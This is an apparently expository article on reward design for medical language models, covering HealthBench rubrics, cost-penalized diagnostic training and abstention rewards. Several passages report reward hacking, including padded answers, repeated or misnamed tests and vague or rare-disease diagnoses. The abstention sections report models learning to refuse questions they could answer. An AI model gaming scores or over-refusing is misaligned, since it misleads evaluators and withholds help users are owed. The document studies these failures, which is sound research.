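OpenAI released the benchmark HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes how 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote a *rubric* for each conversation, which is a list of criteria that a response should meet or avoid. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A second language model acts as the grader and decides which criteria the response meets. The score is

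$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points available}}$$

The conversations fall into seven themes. In one, context seeking, the user has left out something important, and a good response asks for the most informative missing facts. The conversation ends after that response, so the rubric has to award points for the question itself.

When the benchmark was released, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o, a model from the previous year. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the top score was 32%. The survey reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than average performance and that models were still unreliable at seeking context. GPT-5 reached 46% on the difficult subset in August 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. A higher total score does not necessarily mean that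 a model asks better questions, because the total also credits accuracy, completeness and clear communication.

Suppose a physician writes this rubric for the man with the tight chest:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says when to call an ambulance | 8 |
| Asks whether exercise makes the tightness worse | 5 |
| Asks about a history of heart disease | 5 |
| Names a cause without asking anything | −6 |

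A response that gives the ambulance advice and asks about exercise scores 13 out of 18, or 72%. One that gives the same advice and asks 15 questions, including both on the list, scores 100%. A response that asked only the two listed questions would also score 100%, but the model isn't told which two the physician chose, so asking all 15 is the better strategy. If the physician had also taken off 6 points for asking more than four questions, the long response would score 67%, below the 72% for the response with one question.

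Developers can use the same scores in training, where group-based methods would reinforce responses like the long one. The Chinese company Baichuan trained its medical model M2 (released in August 2025) with simulated patients and rubrics that another model generated during training. M2 scored above 32% on the difficult part of HealthBench, about as high as the best model when the benchmark came out. This shows that rubric training can raise rubric scores, but not whether any extra questions the model asked led to better advice.

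This kind of grading can reward padding. In experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, it rewarded Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for covering several versions of a film. A medical model could hedge in the same way by naming every possible cause so that its response includes the right one. The experiments used factual questions and did not train a model on a rubric, so they show that the loophole exists but do not measure how much models learn to exploit it in medical training.

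### How far the parallel goes

| | Patient management problems | Key-feature problems | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns points | Every indicated choice | A few decisive steps | Whatever the physicians listed |
| Cost of an extra question | 0 to 12 points, depending on its category | Nothing up to a limit, then the whole point | Nothing, unless a criterion penalizes it |
| After a question | The candidate sees the finding | The exam may supply more facts | The conversation ends |
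| Number of cases | 10–12 in half a day | 30–40 in half a day | 5,000 |

One of the main objections to patient management problems is that it is difficult to judge someone from ten or so cases. This hardly applies to a model, which can answer thousands (last row). But experts still disagree with each other, and a model still has an incentive to collect points by being thorough.

That incentive is probably stronger for a model than it was for a medical candidate. A candidate sat the exam once or twice and had learned medicine mainly from patients and teachers, whereas a model in training can produce many thousands of responses, and each score changes its behavior. The Council advises examiners to weight correct responses equally, because unequal weights don't make the scores more reliable. This advice is sensible for ranking candidates but not for setting a training reward, because two sets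 of weights may rank today's models in the same order and still lead to very different habits when used in training.

Candidates in the old exams also chose from a printed list, which reminded them of questions they might have forgotten, whereas a chatbot has to think of its own. If it asks nothing, it may have recognized the illness, as an experienced doctor would, or it may not have noticed that information is missing. The survey found that models were unreliable at seeking context, which suggests that the second explanation was common in 2025. A rubric that favors thoroughness could help a model that asks too little, until the model starts to ask too much.

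HealthBench has separate criteria for each conversation, so its physicians can reward the right question for that patient instead of a generic list. But patient management problems also had a separate key for each case, and their scoring still often favored thoroughness. Key-feature questions instead credit only the decisive steps and limit the number of choices. A rubric for a chatbot would need to do both, or replace the limit with a penalty for each question, as in the reward that Murphy and Saenz used.

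Developers could check a rubric by taking a good response and adding questions whose answers could not change the advice. If the score stays the same or rises, the rubric does not discourage padding. They should also include cases where the user has already supplied everything relevant and the best response asks nothing, just as the Council almost always offers candidates the option "None".

*First-year medical students’ calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities* uses two simple measures that can separate useful inquiry from indiscriminate inquiry. *Effectiveness* is the share of the essential questions that a student asked, and *efficiency* is the share of the student's questions that were essential. If a case has six essential questions, a model that asks five of them and one other question scores 83% on both measures. A model that asks all six and 18 others scores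 100% for effectiveness and 25% for efficiency. A rubric that credits only the essential questions would score the second model higher.

Repeating the comparison by Hodges and colleagues would be a harder test. Experienced doctors and students would answer the same messages. A rubric that gives more credit for decisive questions should not score the students higher when the doctors' advice is at least as good.

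The most convincing evidence would come from training two copies of a model. A developer could train one on full rubrics and the other on the decisive criteria alone, with a small penalty for each question. Both would then talk to simulated patients who answer their questions, and an evaluator would score the final advice by its consequences, without using either rubric. If the first copy asked more questions but gave no better advice, training on the full rubrics would have made it thorough for its own sake. If its advice was better by enough to justify the extra questions, some of the criteria removed as unimportant must have mattered.

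## Training diagnostic models to pay for each test

To find out whether a model's questions improve its advice, a developer has to let the model see the answers and then score its advice. For medical tests, hospital records and published case reports can supply the answers. A program shows the model how a patient first presented and hides the rest of the record. The model orders tests one at a time, the program looks up each result, and the case ends when the model names a diagnosis. In the simplest version, the model scores 1 if its diagnosis matches the record, minus a penalty for each test.

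### Diagnosis with a running bill

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the doctor or model being evaluated asks for it. Each visit or test adds its US price to a running bill.

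| | Correct diagnoses | Average bill per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO involves no training. It instructs one model to play a panel of five doctors, who keep a list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests that add little, and check for mistakes. These instructions cut o3's diagnostic costs by about 70% without changing its accuracy. The comparison is fairly convincing because it used the same model, cases and prices with and without the instructions. Combining several runs raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points but added $4,788 per case, or about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis.

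The comparison with physicians is much weaker. The 21 doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines, reference books or colleagues. In practice, a generalist with a case like these would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The journal also chooses its cases for their difficulty, so a score of 20% is weak evidence of how these doctors treat ordinary patients. None of the patients was healthy, so a system's score wouldn't fall if it often found rare diseases in healthy people. If the published case lacks a result that someone asks for, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible one.

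### How CDPR scores a single test

Instructions can make a model thriftier, but training can build the trade-off into the model itself. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 23,377 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a US hospital. If the reward depends only on the final diagnosis, a run that orders two tests scores the same as one that orders seven and reaches the same answer. Deducting the whole bill at the end would separate the two runs, but it wouldn't show which of the seven tests were wasteful. CDPR, short for "counterfactual diagnostic process reward", therefore compares individual tests with what the model might have done instead. It rates each possible course of a case by the utility

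$$U = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.05\,N_{\text{tests}} - 0.02\,C - 0.10\,N_{\text{unavailable}}$$

The first term is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. *N*<sub>tests</sub> is the number of tests, *C* is what they cost, and *N*<sub>unavailable</sub> is the number of requests for tests that aren't in the record. Training goes as follows:

1. The model works through each case four times.
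2. At each step, the program samples the model's next action eight times. It selects the steps where the samples disagree enough, along with those where two of the four runs had the same information but did different things.
3. At each selected step, it takes up to four of the actions the model was considering. It plays each one forward four times, for at most three more steps before the model has to give a diagnosis.
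4. It averages *U* over the four continuations of each action.
5. The action the model really took earns its own average minus the average for all the candidates.
6. The program adds half of this amount to the 1 or 0 for the final diagnosis, and group-based training compares the totals of the four runs.

Suppose the model is uncertain whether to order an ultrasound, order a CT scan or diagnose immediately, and the average utilities of these options are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.40, so the ultrasound scores 0.15, the CT scan 0 and the immediate diagnosis -0.15. The value-of-information programs described earlier make a similar estimate before asking a patient each question, whereas CDPR makes it only during training.

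According to the paper's main text, the model being trained simulates what would follow each alternative, but according to the appendix, a frozen copy of the original model does this. If the appendix is right, a test earns credit only when the original model can use its result.

Peng and colleagues tested the trained model on 750 other MIMIC-IV cases, along with versions that each left out part of the reward:

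| Reward in training | Correct diagnoses | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.4% | 1.38 | $39.80 |
| Final diagnosis only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |
| CDPR | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| CDPR without the charge per test | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 |
| CDPR without the charge for money | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 |
| CDPR without the charge for unavailable tests | 50.6% | 4.85 | $62.50 |

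Rewarding the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 15 points. CDPR added about 6 more and cut spending on tests by 30%. When tests were free, the model ordered only 2.55 of the roughly seven it could have ordered per case. Training without a price on tests therefore doesn't always produce a model that orders every test, at least in a training run of this length.

Of the two main charges, the one for money led the model to choose less expensive tests, and the one per test led it to order fewer. Without the charge for money, the model ordered about as many tests as before, but the average test cost $36 instead of $17. Without the charge per test, it ordered nearly twice as many, mostly cheap ones. The table shows accuracy falling by 1.0 to 2.5 points when a charge was removed, but differences that small could be chance in a sample of 750. In theory, removing a charge shouldn't make a model less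 accurate, because it could still order the same tests.

The set-up made it easier to score well on accuracy. The model's instructions list common diagnoses in this setting, including acute appendicitis. In the example record that Peng and colleagues print, the abdominal CT report is just "acute appendicitis", so ordering the scan reveals the answer. GPT-5.4 judged the diagnoses in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what GPT-5.4 accepts. Stronger support for the method comes from three physicians who rated 300 intermediate decisions without knowing which model had made them. They gave CDPR 4.5 out of 5 for cost-effectiveness and the next best model 4.0.

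### What a price implies

Penalizing a model for the money it spends on tests implicitly sets a dollar value on a correct diagnosis. If a correct diagnosis earns 1 point and each dollar spent subtracts *w* points, that value is 1/*w* dollars. A test is then worth ordering when it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than *w* times its price in dollars.

This matters when one model is more accurate and another is cheaper. Peng and colleagues also tested their model on 952 inpatients from a private hospital, comparing it with other models, including DiagAgent-14B. Qiu, Wu and colleagues had trained DiagAgent-14B in *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) by having it practise on a model that generates test results.

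| | Correct diagnoses | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPR | 30.1% | 1.24 | $16.58 |
| DiagAgent-14B | 34.2% | 5.32 | $263.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 1.17 | $67.39 |

DiagAgent was 4.2 points more accurate than CDPR and cost about $247 more per case, so each extra correct diagnosis cost

$$\frac{263.17 - 16.58}{0.3424 - 0.3006} \approx \$5{,}900$$

Peng and colleagues prefer their own model because it costs a sixteenth as much, though it is about four points less accurate. They are right only if a correct diagnosis is worth less than $5,900. If a year in full health is worth $100,000, as in the Cleveland Clinic analysis of blood clots, $5,900 is the value of about three weeks in full health. The private data set includes both blocked intestines and harmless liver cysts, so no single value for a correct diagnosis suits all its patients.

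The $5,900 estimate is also uncertain. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, the true difference in accuracy, given 952 patients, could be from about zero to eight points. Each extra correct diagnosis would cost around $3,000 if the difference were eight points, and the additional spending would be wasted if it were zero.

In any case, DiagAgent is the wrong alternative to compare. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than either of the trained models and cost about a quarter as much as DiagAgent. Its advantage over CDPR was 6.9 points for $51 more, or about $735 for each extra correct diagnosis, which is less than three days of full health at the same rate. On these figures, a hospital that values a diagnosis at more than $735 should use GPT-5.4, one that values it at less should use CDPR, and neither should use DiagAgent. (The bills cover only the tests, not the cost of running the models.)

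The weights in CDPR's utility seem to imply a much lower value for a correct diagnosis. If *C* is in plain dollars (the paper doesn't give its scale), then at 0.02 points per dollar a correct diagnosis is worth $50, or about four hours of full health. An abdominal CT scan, listed at $29.73, would then lose 0.05 + 0.59 = 0.64 points, so it would have to raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by 64 percentage points to be worth ordering.

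On that reading, the trained model's average result on MIMIC-IV has a utility of about 0.53 − 0.11 − 0.73 = −0.31, even before any charge for unavailable tests, whereas guessing without ordering any tests can't score below zero. Either the program rescaled the dollars, or the charge influenced training less than the formula suggests. The second explanation is at least partly true, because CDPR gives a full point for the final diagnosis without subtracting any charges, then adds only half of the utility comparison. In a single scored decision, a right diagnosis therefore counts for 1.5 points and a dollar for 0.01, which implies that a right diagnosis is worth $150, still far below $735.

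A developer can instead start from the dollar value of a correct diagnosis. If that value is $5,900, each dollar spent on tests should reduce the reward by 1/5,900, or about 0.00017 points. The flat penalty of 0.05 points per test would then equal $295 for the patient's time and discomfort, which is probably too much for a blood test.

The penalty for ordering a test depends on the price list as much as on the weight. Peng and colleagues took their price for an abdominal CT scan, $29.73, from US Medicare fee schedules, whereas *ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists one at $800. With the same weight, the second price makes the penalty about 27 times as large.

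### Paying for progress toward the diagnosis

CDPR values a test by whether the model ends up right. Ma and colleagues also give credit for getting closer. They leave the diagnostic model unchanged and train a small separate program to decide whether to buy the next piece of evidence. After each piece, the diagnostic model ranks the possible diagnoses. If the right one moves from rank *r*<sub>before</sub> to rank *r*<sub>after</sub>, the evidence earns

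$$\frac{1}{r_{\text{after}}} - \frac{1}{r_{\text{before}}} - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{highest price}}$$

Moving the right diagnosis from fourth place to first earns 0.75 before the charge, and moving it from fifth to second earns 0.3. The most expensive test on the list reduces the reward by 0.5, which cancels the gain from moving the diagnosis from second place to first. The charge depends on relative price, so a $300 eye scan incurs the full charge if no test on the list costs more, but a fifth of it if the list includes a $1,500 biopsy.

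This reward gives the program something to learn from even when its final answer is wrong, but a test earns no reward if it leaves the ranking of diagnoses unchanged. Suppose a strained muscle is the most likely diagnosis and a heart attack is second. A test that raises the chance of a heart attack from 2% to 15% without changing the ranking earns no reward, even though the patient should then go to hospital.

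With GPT-4o making the diagnoses on image-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the program reached 48.3% accuracy at $721 per case. When GPT-4o was given all the evidence, it reached 46.7% at $1,125. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the 36% saving is large.

Ma and colleagues counted 175 cases across their experiments in which the program was right with some of the evidence and the diagnostic model was wrong with all of it. That count excludes the reverse cases. A more balanced comparison comes from a test in which they added two irrelevant items to each of 200 cases. Only the program was right in 42 cases, and only the model with all the evidence was right in 18. Free information can't harm an ideal reasoner, because she can ignore it, but these models, which are now several generations old, sometimes failed to do so.

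Ma and colleagues also reran MAI-DxO, which reached 61.0% accuracy using an average of 3.5 pieces of evidence, while ActiveMedAgent reached 62.5% using an average of 2.0. This isn't a fair test of MAI-DxO, because they converted its free-form questions into requests for items on a short fixed list.

They also varied the weight on cost. With no charge for tests, accuracy was 62.5% at $788 per case. With a weight of 10 instead of the usual 0.5, it was 60.9% at $298. The extra 1.6 points therefore cost about $31,000 per additional correct diagnosis, although a difference that small may not be real. (The paper's text gives a 55% saving for 1.4 points of accuracy at a weight of 5, but its table shows 47% for 1.1 points.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already taken this idea further for laboratory tests, by looking for the best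 policy at every budget instead of fixing one price in advance. A hospital can then choose a policy based on how much it values a correct diagnosis, which it can't do with a single trained model.

### Paying for the tests in the record

Developers can also reward a model for ordering the tests that appear in the record. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients and trained a 27-billion-parameter model on them. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point, and the tests could earn up to 0.4 more. In one version, the test reward was the number of tests that were in both the model's orders and the report, divided by the number that were in either. A model that ordered four of a report's ten tests and nothing else would earn 0.4.

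Hsu and colleagues saw that this rewards a model for covering the list, whether or not the tests help. Their preferred version counts a test only if the model's leading diagnosis is no farther from the correct one after the test than before. They measure distance in steps through a network that links related diseases. If the leading diagnosis moved farther from the correct one after one of the four tests, the model would earn 0.3 instead of 0.4.

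| Test reward | Accuracy, standard benchmark | Accuracy, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% |
| Overlap with the report | 75% | 73% |
| Overlap, unless the diagnosis gets worse | 77% | 73% |

Rewarding tests clearly helped, but the restriction made little difference to accuracy, since the 77% varied by about 2.4 points between runs. The restriction had more effect on behavior, reducing the share of tests after which the diagnosis got worse from 15.2% to 4.6%.

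The restricted reward still gives credit for tests that don't change the diagnosis. Hsu and colleagues chose this so that a model that is right early doesn't lose credit and has no reason to keep changing its diagnosis. But a model that already has the right diagnosis can then earn another 0.1 for each further test from a list of ten, until it reaches the cap. This is the bonus for testing discussed earlier, but here no fee offsets it, apart from a small penalty for repeating tests. About 60% of the trained model's tests moved its diagnosis neither closer to the truth nor farther from it. Some of those were probably still worth ordering, because a useful test often confirms what a doctor already thinks.

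On 100 of the rare-disease cases, the trained model spent $1,011 per case and got 70% right, compared with $841 and 46% before training. Each extra correct diagnosis cost about $710, even though the reward did not penalize spending. These bills, like CDPR's, are based on Medicare fees. But the first test here cost $264 on average, while CDPR's tests cost about $17 each. The cases differ, but a gap this large is a reason not to compare bills between papers.

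Hsu and colleagues tried other, more generous rewards, but these failed. When they gave partial credit for tests similar to those in the report, the model learned to order tests that had similar names but served different purposes. When they gave partial credit for similar diagnoses, it settled on the wrong disease of the right organ. The model also repeated tests under different names, so they added the penalty for repeats.

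In a separate experiment, Hsu and colleagues reduced redundant testing without charging for tests. They trained a smaller model to imitate diagnostic sequences written by stronger models, after removing steps in which the tests had no clear connection to the changes in diagnosis that followed. A clinician who didn't know which model was which judged 18% of the trained model's tests redundant, compared with 49% before training.

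### Paying for tests that a judge approves

A record isn't needed if another model can judge which tests deserve credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for pathology, where doctors examine tissue and order further stains to identify a disease. The model being trained lists possible diagnoses and proposes tests. It receives a bonus of 0.1 if a larger model judges that the tests would distinguish between those diagnoses.

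This is closer to the purpose of a test than measuring overlap with a record, because a test can earn credit even if the original doctors never ordered it. But the reward subtracts nothing for each test, so a model that proposes ten stains when two would be enough still gets the 0.1 bonus if the judge accepts the longer list. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether distinguishing between the diagnoses would change the treatment, so it could reward a test like the virus swab described earlier.

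Most of the reward comes from the diagnosis, and a correct one earns more if it is near the top of a short list. At the first stage, a correct diagnosis in a list of three earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. The model also got around this scoring by adding rare diseases to every list and giving vague diagnoses that could match many cases. Hua and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.3 and gave the judge stricter instructions.

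The trained model's first list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 64.8% of cases, slightly more often than any rival's. But after seeing test results, it ranked the right diagnosis first in only 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for QwQ-32B, a larger general model. It had learned to propose good candidates better than to use the test results. When the researchers compared rewards, they varied only how the diagnosis was scored, so the comparison doesn't show what the bonus for tests contributed.

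Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, train three skills instead: forming a hypothesis about the diagnosis, estimating how likely it is to be right, and deciding efficiently whether to test further. The threshold formulas depend on the second skill. The experiments cover only four abdominal diseases, so the uncertainty is much easier to estimate than in a case where almost any diagnosis is possible.

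### Tests that nobody ordered

A record contains results only for tests that a doctor ordered. CDPR deducts 0.10 points when the model requests any other test, twice the flat deduction for a test whose result is in the record. This makes sense in the simulation, where such a request returns no result. In a hospital, though, the test would usually be available, and the model has learned to avoid it because the doctors in the training records did not order it.

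As described earlier, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency doctors left many patients at high risk of a blocked heart artery untested. If one of those patients was sent home with a diagnosis of muscle strain, a model trained on the record loses 0.10 for requesting the troponin test the doctors should have ordered. If it then correctly diagnoses a heart attack, it also misses the point for a right answer, because the recorded diagnosis is muscle strain. Training on such records can't correct the doctors' mistake and may teach the model to repeat it.

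Rewarding overlap with doctors' tests trains a model even more directly to copy doctors' habits, including ordering tests for legal or financial reasons. Overlap is also a poor guide to diagnostic skill. On the rare-disease cases in Hsu and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5.4 had the lowest share of tests that matched the reports (42%) but the highest accuracy (82%).

Whether a test result is available can also reveal what the treating doctors suspected. If the program replies that a test is unavailable, the doctors probably didn't suspect the disease that test detects, while an available result for an unusual test suggests that they did. A model can learn to use these clues in training, but it won't have them when it assesses a new patient before any doctor has.

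Some researchers fill the gaps with simulated results. Hua and colleagues use a program that first looks for a real result in the case report. If there isn't one, a language model writes a result based on the true diagnosis and a database of how often each disease produces each finding. In their evaluation, about 85% of the simulated results were correct. But because the simulator is given the diagnosis, its results may fit the disease more neatly than real ones do. If so, tests would seem more informative than they are, and the diagnostic model would learn to order too many.

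Studies that give every patient the same test avoid both problems. In the ambulance study of troponin, for example, the researchers had blood samples from all 704 patients, whatever the paramedics suspected. These studies usually cover only one or two tests, so they are more useful for checking a trained model than for training one.

### Costs that aren't on the bill

The charges in these rewards are mostly in dollars, which leaves out much of a test's burden on the patient. Ma and colleagues list an abdominal CT scan at $800, 20 minutes and 8 millisieverts of radiation, which is a few years' worth of natural background exposure. They list a biopsy at $1,500 and an hour, with the highest score for invasiveness. Their reward counts only the dollars, so it penalizes a biopsy slightly less than twice as much as a scan. They suggest that a hospital could replace the price with a weighted total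 of price, time, radiation and invasiveness, but the hospital would have to choose the weights.

They also warn that a model could learn to save money by ordering too few expensive tests for patients with rare or ambiguous illnesses. It would look efficient while delaying the care those patients need. The most common cause of error was committing to a diagnosis too early, which accounted for 14 of the 48 errors they classified by cause.

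When delay is counted, the cheaper of two tests can carry the larger penalty. In the example record from Peng and colleagues, the woman with appendicitis had a urine culture for $8.50 and a CT scan for $29.73. A model penalized only for the price of tests has a reason to try the culture first, but a culture usually takes a day or more, and her appendix could burst in that time. Suppose the developer values a correct diagnosis at $5,900 and a day's delay for a patient like her at $500. The penalty for the culture then rises from 0.001 points to 0.086, while the penalty for the scan stays at 0.005. A day's wait does almost no harm to someone who may have a harmless kidney cyst, so the penalty for delay has to depend on the patient as well as the test.

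## What training does to a reward for abstaining

The threshold formulas give the behavior that earns the most points, but training doesn't always produce it. Each training step makes a small change based on the model's current responses, and a series of these changes can leave the model with a habit that scores worse than one it could have learned. Rewards that let a model say "I don't know" are prone to this problem.

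### A reward with three levels

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested one of the simplest rewards of this kind: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used group-based training on factual questions, and in one set-up gave the model retrieved documents to read first. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B in that set-up:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
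|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half, and the model also gave more right answers than before training. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. When the reward treated abstentions as errors, the model almost never abstained.

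The same three-level reward worked less well on another set of factual questions in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B's share of right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83% of the questions. In a run with only 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on every question.

They call this the *abstention trap*. Most of the groups of responses that affect how the model learns to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose five of eight responses are wrong and score −1 each, and the other three are abstentions and score 0. The average score is −0.625, so the abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question.

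However, some of this abstaining is correct under the reward. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that under this reward a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Before training, Qwen was right on only 34% of the questions it answered, so it should have abstained on many of them. Training raised its score from −21.5 to 6.8 points per 100 questions, even though it lost half its right answers. Abstaining on every question is still a failure, because it scores 0 when a better policy is available.

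Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for abstaining, which moves the threshold:

| Abstention credit in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with credit 0 | Score with credit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that a credit of 0 gives the best balance, but they compared the three models using a score that also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with a credit of 0.5 does best. The experiment shows that the credit changes behavior in the expected direction, but not which credit is right.

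### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues explain how a model can end up refusing everything. Suppose the error penalty is 4.5, so the threshold for answering is 82%, and four out of five training questions are hard. If the model is right 25% of the time on hard questions and 95% on easy ones, answering earns an average of −3.1 points on a hard question and 0.7 on an easy one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But a model that starts by answering everything loses an average of about 2.4 points per question, so the first training steps mostly push it to answer less.

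This push to abstain on hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones, because the same parameters affect how likely it is to answer every question. Later training steps could in principle undo this, since answers to easy questions still earn points.

The trouble is that those later steps become tiny. Let *s* be the probability that the model answers a question, and let *v* be the log-odds of answering, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). In the simplest version of the analysis, each step changes *v* in proportion to

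$$s(1-s)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)*p* − λ, is the average score for answering. The rest, with strength β, pulls the model back toward its original log-odds, *v*₀. Developers often add it to stop training from changing a model too much. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) multiplies both parts. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal that an answer would earn points and almost no pull back to its old behavior. Meanwhile, its average score rises from −2.4 toward 0, so a developer watching the score would think training was going well.

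Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that were not in the training set and that the model could nearly always answer. The median probability that it would answer them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that this signal had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

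The small model had not recovered after 8,000 steps. A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed just as quickly and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, but then recovered. A developer who stopped training at step 5,000 would have missed this. By the end, the larger model's median probability of answering the easy questions was back to 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65.

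Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL did not collapse because its questions were easier relative to the penalty, so answering everything may not have lost points on average. That fits the results with retrieved documents, where Llama had more right answers than wrong ones before training. It fits the results without documents less well, since Qwen2.5-7B began with 17.5 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, yet after training it still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. So even when answering everything loses points on average, a model doesn't always learn to refuse every question, at least if the loss is small. Che and colleagues chose a mixture with a large loss, and their model had to use its first word to choose between answering and refusing. They did not test refusals in free text.

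In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and various credits for abstaining. Before training, the 2-billion-parameter model got 47% right and the 4-billion-parameter model got 67%.

| Abstention credit | Threshold | Smaller model abstained | Larger model abstained |
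|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The smaller model went from abstaining on 7% of questions to abstaining on 78% once the threshold passed its average accuracy, as the theory would predict. With a credit of 0.3, it answered nothing. Some questions were probably still worth answering, because with a credit of 0 the model had been right on about 71% of the questions it chose to answer, which is above the 65% threshold for a credit of 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a developer needs to know how accurate the model is on the training questions before choosing an abstention credit.

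### How a penalty of 4.5 can become a penalty of 1

The collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B happened with a training method that compares each response's score with the average score of the others. Many methods, including the one behind TruthRL and KARL, also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This *group normalization* can erase the developer's chosen penalty.

Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and one is an answer with score *r*. The average is *r*/8, so the answer differs from it by 7*r*/8. The standard deviation is √7 |*r*|/8. Dividing one by the other gives

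$$\frac{7r/8}{\sqrt{7}\,|r|/8} = \pm\sqrt{7} \approx \pm 2.65$$

The size of *r* cancels out. A wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty was 1, 4.5 or 9, and a right answer gets +2.65. Training then favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, although with a penalty of 4.5 the threshold should be 82%. An answer that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.65 points on average under the developer's rule, but training makes the model more likely to give it.

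This happens only when answers are rare within a group. When most responses are answers, a larger penalty still has a larger effect. For questions between the two thresholds, the two effects oppose each other, and Che and colleagues calculate that they balance when the model answers about once per group. How often it answers such a question would then depend on how many responses the developer samples per question, which developers usually choose to fit their computing budget.

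Leaving out the division preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Another common technique, discarding groups in which every response scores the same, doesn't prevent it either, because the developer has to generate many more responses to find each useful group.

### Credits that adapt to the question

Several groups have tried to avoid these problems by adjusting the credit for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fixed credit can fail. The researchers trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no credit for abstaining, it got 49% right. With a credit of 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the questions, although by the formula it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. The likely reason is that it rarely found the right answer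 early in training, while refusing always earned credit. When the researchers first used 5,000 examples to teach the model to search, it refused only 24% of the questions even with a credit of 0.2.

The paper's own method, AWA-RL, first measures how often the model gets each training question right when it can't abstain. If that share is *p*, the credit for abstaining starts at 1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1, and the method lowers the credit if the model abstains more than expected. With γ = 0.2, the model got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong, compared with 48.8% and 27.3% for a model given the same preparation and a fixed credit of 0.2.

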